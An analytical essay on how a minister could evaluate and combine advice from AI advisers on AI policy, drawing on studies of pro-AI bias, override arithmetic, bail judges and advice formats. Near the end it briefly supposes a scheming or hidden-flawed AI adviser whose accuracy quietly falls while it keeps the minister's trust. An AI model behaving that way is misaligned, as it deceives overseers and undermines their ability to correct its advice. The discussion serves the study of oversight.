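Take one adviser who is right 70% of the time and another who is right 60% of the time. To detect the difference with the usual standards, a test should give a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and notice a real one 80% of the time. The standard formula for the number of decisions each adviser needs is:

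> n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.65 is the average of the two success rates. The result is about 356 decisions for each adviser. A minister who makes one such decision a month would need nearly 30 years to score one adviser.

Larger differences take fewer decisions to detect. About 32 decisions each would be enough to distinguish an adviser who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. Asking both advisers about the same decisions would also reduce the number needed, provided they usually gave the same answer. If exactly one of them was right in only a fifth of the cases, about 155 decisions would be enough to tell 70% from 60%. A government could collect that many by pooling decisions across departments, but that would show how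 good the advisers are at government decisions in general, not at decisions about AI.

Event forecasts are far easier to collect. Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament, but the 99 that both professionals and bots answered were too few to show which team was better.

All these numbers depend on people being able to tell afterwards whether a decision was right. People almost certainly can't tell whether Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was right to delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

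If an AI adviser had recommended the delay, nobody could check afterwards how much the delay changed when dangerous capabilities arrived. If they arrive in 2028, there will be no record of when they would otherwise have arrived. A shift of two or three days is also far too small to detect when good forecasters misjudge the pace of progress by a quarter or more.

The delay was also meant to make the model safer and harder to steal. People can check whether the security work got done, but not which thefts or failures it prevented.

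### Do AI advisers favour AI?

For a minister who oversees AI companies, a leaning towards AI would be particularly awkward.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 language models for a bias toward AI. They first asked the models, without mentioning AI, for lists of five recommendations on what to study, where to invest, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. An AI-related option appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. This doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear, and recommending it may simply be good advice for someone starting a company in 2026.

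In their next test, the researchers had the models estimate the salaries of real American jobs and compared the estimates with official records. The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11% on average and for similar non-AI jobs by 3.5%, and every model overestimated the AI jobs by more. The researchers then swapped only the job titles, keeping details such as occupation, place and industry the same. An AI title raised the estimated salary by about 10%, while the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches. Trabelsi and colleagues found a similar pattern when models estimated how many degrees and certificates colleges had awarded in AI and in other computing programmes.

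This is good evidence that the models overrate AI in some ways, but questions about salaries are very different from questions about safety policy. An adviser that overrates AI might exaggerate what users would gain from getting the new model three weeks sooner, and recommend raising no objection. Or it might exaggerate how powerful the model is, and therefore how dangerous, and recommend the delay. These results don't show which effect would be larger.

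The minister's staff could find out with a similar swap, giving the adviser the same evidence page but replacing the AI model with, say, trading software that had switched off its own log in 6 of 200 tests. If the adviser recommended a delay for the trading software but not for the AI model, the difference would need a good reason.

A 2025 experiment with executives seems to support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In the Harvard Business Review article *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe showing nearly 300 managers and executives the recent share price of AI chipmaker Nvidia and asking them to predict it a month ahead. According to Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, each person first made a private forecast, then half consulted ChatGPT and the rest talked to one another.

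The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

The optimism might equally come from a leaning towards AI or from extrapolating a rising trend. A single company's share price is also a poor test of judgment, because the same optimism would have looked like skill if the shares had jumped. The change in confidence is more worrying, because the executives became surer of their forecasts even though the forecasts had got worse. That is a danger for a leader who consults a chatbot instead of her staff. However, these executives used an ordinary chatbot from 2025 or earlier, not one of the specialised systems that now match superforecasters.

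## When a human final say makes decisions worse

Even a minister who takes her AI adviser's verdicts seriously normally keeps the final say so that she can accept the good advice and reject the bad. But if the adviser is right more often than she is, and she can't tell its good advice from its bad, her overrides will do more harm than good.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose the AI adviser is right about 80% of yes-or-no decisions and the minister about 70%. (Whether advisers really are more accurate than leaders depends on the kind of question, as the last section showed.) Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. Out of 100 decisions:

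| | Minister right | Minister wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 56 | 24 |
| AI wrong | 14 | 6 |

Her final say matters only in the 38 decisions where they disagree. Let h be how often she overrides the adviser when she is right and it is wrong, and f how often she overrides it when it is right and she is wrong. Then:

> Accuracy = 0.80 + 0.14h − 0.24f

If she always insists on her own view, h and f are both 1 and accuracy falls to her own 70%. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, accuracy is 75%. She beats the adviser's 80% only if h is more than 1.71 times f (0.24 ÷ 0.14).

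A minister who overrides the AI in 60% of the disagreements where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong makes the correct decision 83.6% of the time. If those rates are 50% and 30%, she is correct 79.8% of the time, slightly less often than if she had accepted every recommendation.

Overriding the adviser improves decisions only if more than half of her overrides are right. She is right in 14 of the 38 disagreements, or 37%, so disagreeing with the adviser is not a good enough reason to override it. She has to pick out the disagreements in which she is probably right, and someone who makes good decisions may not be good at that.

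The minister and her adviser will often make the same mistakes, because they have read the same test results. If both are wrong in 15 decisions out of 100 instead of 6, she alone is right in only 5 and the adviser alone in 15:

> Accuracy = 0.80 + 0.05h − 0.15f

When the mistakes are correlated, overriding improves accuracy only if h is more than three times f. The minister with h at 60% and f at 20%, who gained 3.6 percentage points when the mistakes were independent, now gains nothing. Even perfect overriding would raise accuracy only to 85%, compared with 94% when the mistakes were independent.

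### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far every mistake has counted the same, but the minister may think letting a faulty model through is three times as bad as asking for a needless delay. How good her overrides have to be then depends on whether she is overruling advice to delay a model or advice to let it through. The table shows the figure h ÷ f has to exceed in each case, if half of all suspect models are faulty and she and the adviser are each as accurate about faulty models as about harmless ones.

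| What the minister does | Independent mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a delay against the adviser's verdict | 0.57 | 1 |
| Raises no objection against the adviser's verdict | 5.14 | 9 |

If their mistakes are independent, she should ask for a delay whenever either of them wants one, even if she can't tell which of them is right. Overruling a recommended delay is justified only if she is more than five times as likely to override when she is right as when she is wrong.

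However, these figures assume that the adviser treats both mistakes as equally bad. If she told it her ratio of three to one, it would recommend more delays and she would have less to correct. A difference over values is a good reason to override, but she can often deal with it once, at the start, instead of in every decision.

A leader may also care about costs that the public doesn't share. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) works through an invented example of a hospital whose doctors use AI to read cancer scans. For every 1,000 patients, the AI helps the doctors find 25 cancers they would have missed, but causes them to miss 10 they would have found. If only the outcomes count, the hospital's score rises from 0.18 to 0.40.

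But Lehner and Yeo assume that later reviews would uncover 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI and only 1% of those found because of it. Each miss that reviewers blame on the AI carries a large penalty for the hospital. These penalties lower its score to 0.15, so it would do better without the AI, even though the AI helps its patients.

The numbers are made up, but something similar happened to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company. A 2023 report found that its taxis caused 94% fewer accidents than comparable human-driven ones. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up under a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. California withdrew the taxis' licence. Lehner and Yeo explain the reaction by saying that no human driver would have made that mistake. A minister might likewise override her adviser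 to avoid the kind of mistake that people would blame on AI, even if this leads to more mistakes overall.

### No rule for combining two opinions is always safe

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no sensible rule for when the minister should override the AI, such as trusting whoever is more confident, is always safe.

Peng and colleagues generously assume that both forecasters are calibrated, so that of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance, 70% happen. They then consider every fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no. Unless the rule essentially always defers to the same forecaster, it is less accurate than the worse forecaster in some situations.

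A small invented example shows how this can happen. The minister and her adviser forecast whether laboratories will agree to 35 requests:

| Number of requests | AI's probability of yes | Minister's probability of yes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | No |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | No |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

Both the AI and the minister are calibrated. The AI gave 30 requests a 90% chance of success, and 27 succeeded. It gave five a 40% chance, and two succeeded. The minister's counts are the same. If each predicts yes whenever the probability is above 50%, each gets 30 out of 35 right. But trusting whoever is more confident gets only 27 right, and so does averaging the two probabilities, because both rules predict yes in all six disagreements.

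Calibration describes how often the AI's 90% forecasts come true overall, not how often they come true when the minister disagrees, which in this example is never. Anyone who had recorded both sets of forecasts would have noticed that the answer was always no when the two disagreed, and could have got at least 33 right.

The one exception is that deferring to a calibrated forecaster who gives exactly 0% or 100% is always safe, whatever the other forecaster thinks. Even a forecast of 95% isn't certain enough. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. This is close to Grove and Meehl's advice to override a formula only for something like a broken leg. The arrangement works only if the person who steps in is right whenever she feels certain, and people who feel certain are quite often wrong.

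The theorem is less relevant to typical cases than its name suggests, because it only rules out a guarantee. A rule that sometimes fails may still help on average. A minister can also read the adviser's reasons, while the rules in the theorem use only the probabilities.

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which combining opinions does work. The first is that people judge independently. If jurors do so and each is right more often than not, a majority vote is more accurate than any one juror. The second is a record of how accurate each party's forecasts have been. The minister and her adviser have read much of the same material, so a record is more promising for them than independence, as long as it covers the same questions for both.

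### Counting the same evidence twice

A minister can also misuse advice without overriding it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's advice as independent of what she already knows, when the two partly rest on the same evidence. For example, if the minister and her adviser have both read the testers' report and both conclude that the log was badly configured, she may feel that a second source has confirmed her view, although both views come from the same six tasks.

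The model compares the average squared error of three ways of making an estimate:

> Person alone = 1 ÷ (P + H)
>
> AI alone = 1 ÷ (P + A)
>
> Person with AI = 1 ÷ (P + H + A) + 2 × overlap × A ÷ (P + H + A)²

P is the strength of what everybody knew beforehand, H is the strength of the person's own evidence, and A is the strength of the AI's. Overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The last term is the penalty for this overlap.

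If P and H are both 1, the best arrangement depends on the AI's strength as follows:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | A below 2.6 | A above 2.6 |
| 67% | A below 0.67 | A from 0.67 to 1.11 | A above 1.11 |
| 85% | A below 1 | Never | A above 1 |

When the overlap is below half, advice always improves the person's estimates, however weak the AI is. Above half, a weak AI makes them worse, because its advice adds little that is new and the person gives too much weight to the part that isn't. With an overlap of 85%, the person and the AI together never do better than the better of the two alone.

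In every row, a strong enough AI does best by itself. But this follows from the assumption that the person never gets better at using its advice. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never make worse decisions by listening to the AI. The minister could come closer to allowing for it correctly by asking the adviser which parts of its case she hasn't already seen. If the answer is "none", its agreement should hardly make her more confident.

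### When nobody knows how good the adviser is

The person in that model knows exactly how reliable the AI is, which leaders hardly ever do. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when someone who doesn't know an AI's reliability can still be sure of gaining from its forecasts.

It is enough that the forecasts follow the truth at least slightly, and that the AI's errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If the errors do tend to go together, she can be sure of a gain only when:

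> Shared error < weakest plausible link between the AI's forecasts and the truth × share of noise in her own forecasts

The more mistakes a leader and the AI share, the more accurate the AI has to be relative to her for its forecasts to help. By contrast, if she knew exactly how the AI's forecasts related to hers and to the truth, any new information in them would help her.

Byun and Wilder then measured how closely the errors of people and GPT-5 models correlate. When both predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. On ForecastBench questions, it was 0.96, which would leave almost no room for a guaranteed gain.

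That second figure looks odd, though, because the human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. The data or the scaling may be inflating the correlation, so 0.22 is probably the safer estimate.

The researchers also tried prompts designed to make the models disagree more with people. Asking for contrarian reasoning turned the correlation negative on the social science experiments, to −0.34, which no other prompt did on either set of questions. The contrarian forecasts were less accurate by themselves, with an average squared error of 0.035, compared with 0.029 for the ordinary forecasts. But combining them cautiously with the human forecasts gave an error about 4% lower than combining the ordinary ones did. A less accurate adviser can therefore be slightly more useful if its mistakes differ from the leader's.

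### What happened in 106 experiments

How often people misuse their final say has to be measured in practice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's models existed. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

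People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). By that second comparison, the loss was 0.27 standard deviations for tasks in which people chose among a fixed set of options. For tasks in which they created something, there was a gain of 0.19, though this could have been chance.

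The average combines opposite effects. Adding a person made results worse by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better than people, but adding the AI improved results by 0.46 when people were better than the AI.

One set of experiments shows both effects with the same design, the same kind of participants and equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
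| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The human final say lowered accuracy by four percentage points on the hotel reviews and raised it by 17 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which in the arithmetic above means their h is much higher than their f. That is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it directly.

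This would mean that the minister's final say is most useful where she is already better than the adviser, and most harmful where she most needs its help. But she may not know which situation she is in. Vaccaro and colleagues compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone, and people often find out which that was only afterwards.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference on average. The experiments varied greatly in their results, and their participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers. None of the experiments measured how a minister would use a current AI system.

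### Feedback may help people use advice

A later reanalysis suggests that explanations can help if people also learn whether their decisions were right. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each decision.

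People and AI together did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone when people received both explanations and feedback, but 0.31 worse when they received explanations without feedback. This makes sense, because persuasive explanations are useful only if people can learn when to believe them.

The evidence is still fairly weak. The gain of 0.30 is based on only 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so something else about the studies with feedback may explain the difference.

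Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with data on individual decisions. When participants had useful signals to learn from, they increasingly followed an AI that performed better than they did. So people may learn from feedback, among other things, to override the AI less.

### Judges and hiring managers who overrule algorithms

Most participants in experiments have little at stake. Bail judges have far more, and they overrule algorithms routinely.

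*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial in 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm, essentially a points system based on criminal history and similar facts, predicted who would miss a court date or get arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

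The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which separates differences in values from mistakes. A judge who ranks people by risk exactly as the algorithm does, and differs only in wanting to release fewer of them, would do no worse than the algorithm in this comparison.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and lenient judges released people whom strict judges would have detained. The researchers used these differences to estimate what would have happened under the algorithm.

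On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

That 10% would have been hard to identify in advance. These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar politics and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the less successful judges put more weight on race and other demographic factors.

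The less successful judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants who had nothing to do with it. A minister who spent July reading about the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face could easily make the same mistake with an unrelated model in December.

Public scrutiny doesn't seem to fix this. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so deferring more often didn't make their decisions noticeably more accurate.

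Hiring managers showed a similar pattern. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into high, middle and low groups, but managers could still hire whomever they wanted. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, relying on the test increased the average time new workers stayed by about 15%.

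Managers who overrode a hiring test's recommendations more often ended up with hires who left sooner on average, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. Managers may care about more than how long someone stays, though the researchers think this is unlikely to explain the result.

Both studies compared people with simple scoring systems that predicted one or two measurable outcomes. The results are stronger evidence about human overrides because people did worse than even these basic systems. But the tasks were less like the minister's decision, for which nobody has agreed on what to measure.

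### A bail trial with a different result

Replacing the judge with an algorithm looked like a bad idea in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of the trial's cases, about 40% of the total. In a random half of them, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation either to release the person without payment or to require cash bail.

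Seeing the recommendation had little effect on the judge's decisions, which matched it in 75.5% of cases when the judge could see it and 69.9% when the judge couldn't. The decisions were no more accurate with the recommendation than without it.

The trial never let the algorithm decide, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have had. Even at its best, it would have required bail from more people who didn't need it. The same was true of Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, when the researchers gave it the same facts about each person. A current model would not necessarily do as badly.

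This result can be reconciled with the findings about the other city's judges because the two studies compared judges with algorithms in different ways. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, while the Wisconsin comparison used the algorithm's own cut-off, which was stricter. In the cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, the algorithm would have required bail in 36.5% and the judge did so in 25.2%. Some of the algorithm's extra mistakes may therefore come from the strict cut-off its designers chose rather than from poor predictions.

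How much this matters depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better than the algorithm if a needless bail requirement is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed appearance. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime by someone released. Many people would think a violent crime is far more than three times as bad as needless bail, and for them the trial doesn't show which was better. But the algorithm wasn't clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

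The Wisconsin judge may also have known more. In a talk of the same title about the trial, Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) mention that judges may see a police officer's account of the arrest and hear from the defence lawyer about the defendant's family or job. In the other city, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the judge should have followed the algorithm, and found only a few, involving people with high scores on several risks at once. Following the algorithm in those cases would have improved accuracy very little. The trial is good evidence that a human final say can be worth keeping when the algorithm's recommendation reflects a poorly chosen trade-off.

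### What carries over to a minister's decisions

The minister rarely finds out whether she was right, so she has even less chance than a judge to learn from her overrides. Her position is closer to that of the participants who received explanations but no feedback, and who had the worst results. The feedback she does get is usually noisy and late, and Berger and colleagues warn that people learn little from such feedback.

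She could still track her record on forecasts that people can check, such as whether laboratories agree to her requests. If 65% of her overrides were right, she would need about 85 overrides to show, by the usual statistical standards, that she was doing better than a coin toss. At one a week, that would take more than a year and a half. The result would also apply only to that kind of forecast, since being good at predicting how laboratories will respond doesn't make her good at judging how dangerous their models are.

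Private information is a better reason to override an AI's recommendation, and ministers have plenty of it. A laboratory's chief executive may have told a minister in confidence that the company was about to postpone the release. An AI adviser that doesn't know this might waste her time by recommending that she ask for a delay.

But if she can safely share the missing information with the adviser, she should do that first and ask again. An override makes most sense when the information is secret or arrives too late to share. It also helps to write down which fact the adviser lacked. If she can't name one, she is probably just reading the same evidence differently, and the bail judges did badly at that.

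Rare disasters are the strongest case for a veto. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, where a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and give false alarms for 1% of healthy people. If their mistakes are independent, a single positive result means only a 6.5% chance of disease, while positive results from both mean an 83% chance.

The same numbers can describe releases, one in 1,000 of which ends in disaster. If the minister is alarmed and her adviser isn't, the chance of disaster is about 2%. A veto is then worthwhile if the disaster would be more than about 47 times as bad as a needless delay. A real catastrophe would easily be that bad, so she should sometimes veto a release even though she expects to be wrong 98% of the time.

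This depends heavily on her raising few false alarms. If she raised them for 10% of harmless releases instead of 1%, the disaster would have to be about 470 times as bad as a needless delay. Refusing also has to be the safer option. If the model would help hospitals repair security flaws that criminals are already exploiting, delaying its release could cause the disaster.

A veto may also protect against an adviser that is much worse than anyone realises. The 80% in the arithmetic should come from measuring the adviser's accuracy on decisions like these, and nobody has done that for AI policy. If a hidden flaw or a scheming AI reduced that figure to 40%, her veto would be valuable because her own judgment is right 70% of the time. But she would have to notice the change. If the adviser had been right for months about whether laboratories would agree to wait, she could easily have come to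 trust it by the time it was badly wrong about something more important.

The minister can defer to the AI on forecasts that can be checked and keep the final say on value judgments. She can then reject a recommendation that relies on values different from hers without claiming to be the better forecaster. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided a task between people and AI in advance. In those three, the combinations did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the difference could easily have been chance.

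## What happens to the decision when the verdict is given, withheld or delayed

The minister's final say helps only if she overrides her adviser in the right cases, and the form of the advice may affect how well she picks them. A verdict could fix her mind on one answer, while a page of evidence could make her think harder or leave her undecided close to the deadline. Several experiments have compared these formats, mostly on small questions with known answers, and no format has clearly worked best.

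### Bluster and Prudence

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) gives a detailed proposal for withholding the verdict. Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgment. One, Bluster, always says what to do and then explains why, even when unsure. The other, Prudence, asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternatives you raise, but never gives an answer. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

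Most AI advisers recommend an option and may explain why. Miller argues that people who see a recommendation tend either to fixate on it or to distrust and ignore it, and that adding an explanation doesn't help much. The explanation gives reasons for the recommended option, so a reader who doubts it learns little about the case for the others. Under Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", the system may narrow the options to a few likely ones. The person then chooses which of them to examine, and the AI supplies evidence for and against each.

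Miller illustrates this with a program for diagnosing skin lesions, which highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven. When a doctor selects one of them, a common skin cancer, the program shows her that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then examine the next diagnosis in the same way.

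If the minister typed that she thought the log was badly configured, such an adviser might answer:

> The argument for is that AI models often remove components that throw errors, and the model left the log alone in 194 of 200 tasks. The argument against is that nobody has yet found an error message from the log in the other six. The testers could look for one this afternoon.

This format gives the leader only evidence, but in response to her own hunch. Some evidence supports Miller's choice to start with the hunch. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

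Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person in charge is accountable and has time to explore. The request to the laboratory fits most of that description, but the other 79 papers in the minister's box don't. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. Miller also admits that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence will probably take more effort.

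Evaluative AI also doesn't help anyone work out how much each outcome matters to the people affected, as Miller acknowledges when comparing formats. The minister would still need something like the weights that Denver's officials supplied for the choice of police bullets.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Two people can be right equally often and still make very different mistakes. Suppose two ministers each review 200 suspect models, of which 100 are faulty:

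| | Faulty models caught | Harmless models wrongly flagged | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister who wants strong evidence of a fault | 63 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 154 of 200 |
| Minister who acts on weaker evidence | 91 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 154 of 200 |

Psychologists distinguish sensitivity from the evidence threshold. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell faulty models from harmless ones. The evidence threshold is the standard of proof that Rudner discussed, which here means how much evidence the person needs before saying there is a fault.

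> Sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)
>
> Threshold = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of faulty models caught, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones flagged. Z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 91% becomes 1.34 and 9% becomes −1.34. Both ministers have a sensitivity of 1.67, but the first has a threshold of 0.50 and the second −0.50. A threshold of zero would mean no leaning towards either answer.

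We can't decide which minister to prefer from accuracy alone. If missing a faulty model is three times as bad as a needless delay, the first minister's mistakes add up to 120 points (37 × 3 + 9) and the second's to 64 (9 × 3 + 37). If needless delays are worse, the first minister is preferable. So an adviser that quietly changed a leader's threshold would change her trade-off between the two mistakes, even if her accuracy stayed the same.

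### A lower threshold wherever a recommendation appeared

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), Benk and Miller tested whether recommendations do this. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The sets contained misleading words, so people could accept a false theme or reject a real one. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The researchers had generated the AI's advice beforehand with GPT-4, and it was right 70% of the time.

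Participants worked under one of five conditions. One group had no AI. The table compares the thresholds of the other four groups with that group's:

| What participants saw | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | 0.19 lower |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | 0.34 lower |
| A recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | 0.21 lower |
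| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, with no recommendation | 0.09 lower, which could be chance |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation, in any form, needed less evidence before they said a theme was there. People who knew more about this kind of task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to how much evidence they needed. The group given only evidence was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds a decision, and the group given only a recommendation was the fastest, at 28.9 seconds.

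Over the session, the groups that saw a plain or an explained recommendation lowered their thresholds further, while the evidence group and the group without AI kept theirs steady. Everyone's sensitivity improved with practice, most of all in the evidence group. That would fit the argument that people learn more by working a problem out, though they practiced on only twenty word puzzles.

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". That name may be too harsh, because people without AI were already very cautious, with a threshold of about 1.16. The explained recommendation lowered it to 0.82. For someone with a sensitivity of 1, that change would raise the hit rate from about 25% to 37% and the false alarm rate from about 5% to 9%. If half the puzzles contained the theme, that person would get slightly more right. The recommendations moved people closer to neutral, and whether that is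 an improvement depends on whether misses or false alarms are worse.

The difference between evidence and a bare recommendation is also less certain than it first looks. Their thresholds differed by only 0.10, with a standard error of 0.06 on each, so the gap could plausibly be due to chance. The difference between evidence and an explained recommendation is much more certain.

If a recommendation makes people readier to say yes, its effect on the minister may depend on whether the adviser asks her if the model was evading scrutiny or if it is safe. She might be readier to agree in either case. In the puzzles, people had to say only whether something was present. Her staff could try the adviser's page with both wordings and see whether the answers change.

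### Evidence with and without the verdict

Withholding the recommendation did improve decisions in an experiment on house prices. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels, but no prediction.

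People who saw only evidence had a better average Brier score than those who saw the AI's prediction (0.267 against 0.290, where lower is better), and both groups took about 18 minutes for the whole task. When the AI was wrong, the evidence group gave the same answer as the AI 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the prediction group. The evidence group also gave a different answer slightly more often when the AI was right (24% against 18%).

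The researchers had chosen the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any format that makes people less likely to agree with it. If people agreed with a better AI at those same rates, and everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then picked the right price, the group with predictions would get more houses right once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. The real threshold would probably be lower, because some people would reject one wrong price and pick another. A leader with a very good adviser may therefore lose accuracy by hiding its verdict.

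Another group in the same experiment saw the evidence behind the AI's prediction but wasn't told which price it supported. They did no better than the people who saw the prediction, and often ignored the evidence. An adviser can't produce a useful evidence page just by deleting the verdict from a recommendation and leaving the supporting reasons.

Evidence can also mislead. For one house, it strongly suggested a medium price, and everyone chose medium, but the price was high. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper about AI decision support, makes the related point that systems that only describe a situation can still favour some goals over others.

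*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from withholding the verdict. In the test, 375 people in Germany each judged four individuals, estimating the probability that each one earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The AI classified 15 of 20 such individuals correctly.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
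|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (Miller's proposal) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance (p = 0.154), partly because scores based on four estimates per person are noisy. Still, the group that worked as Miller proposed had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 expected from pure guessing. Only 63% of that group opened the evidence in every round, as Miller had feared.

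One possible reason for the different results is that the AI in the income study was right 75% of the time, and the one in the house-price study only half the time. The house-price participants also saw the evidence automatically, while the people in Kornowicz's last group had to click for it. Miller co-wrote both the house-price study and the word-puzzle study, so more tests by researchers with no stake in the proposal would be useful.

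### Trauma clinicians under time pressure

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) studied thirty-five clinicians from six American hospital systems. With about two minutes for each case, they watched simulated emergencies involving injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For some cases they had no AI. For others, a screen gathered the important findings as they came in, and for the rest it also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end. The researchers made a quarter of the recommendations wrong on purpose.

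| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Evidence and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Evidence and recommendation against evidence | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the first format did better. Only the combination of evidence and recommendation clearly beat having no AI. It also did better than evidence alone, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15), so the results slightly favour giving the verdict but don't establish that it helps.

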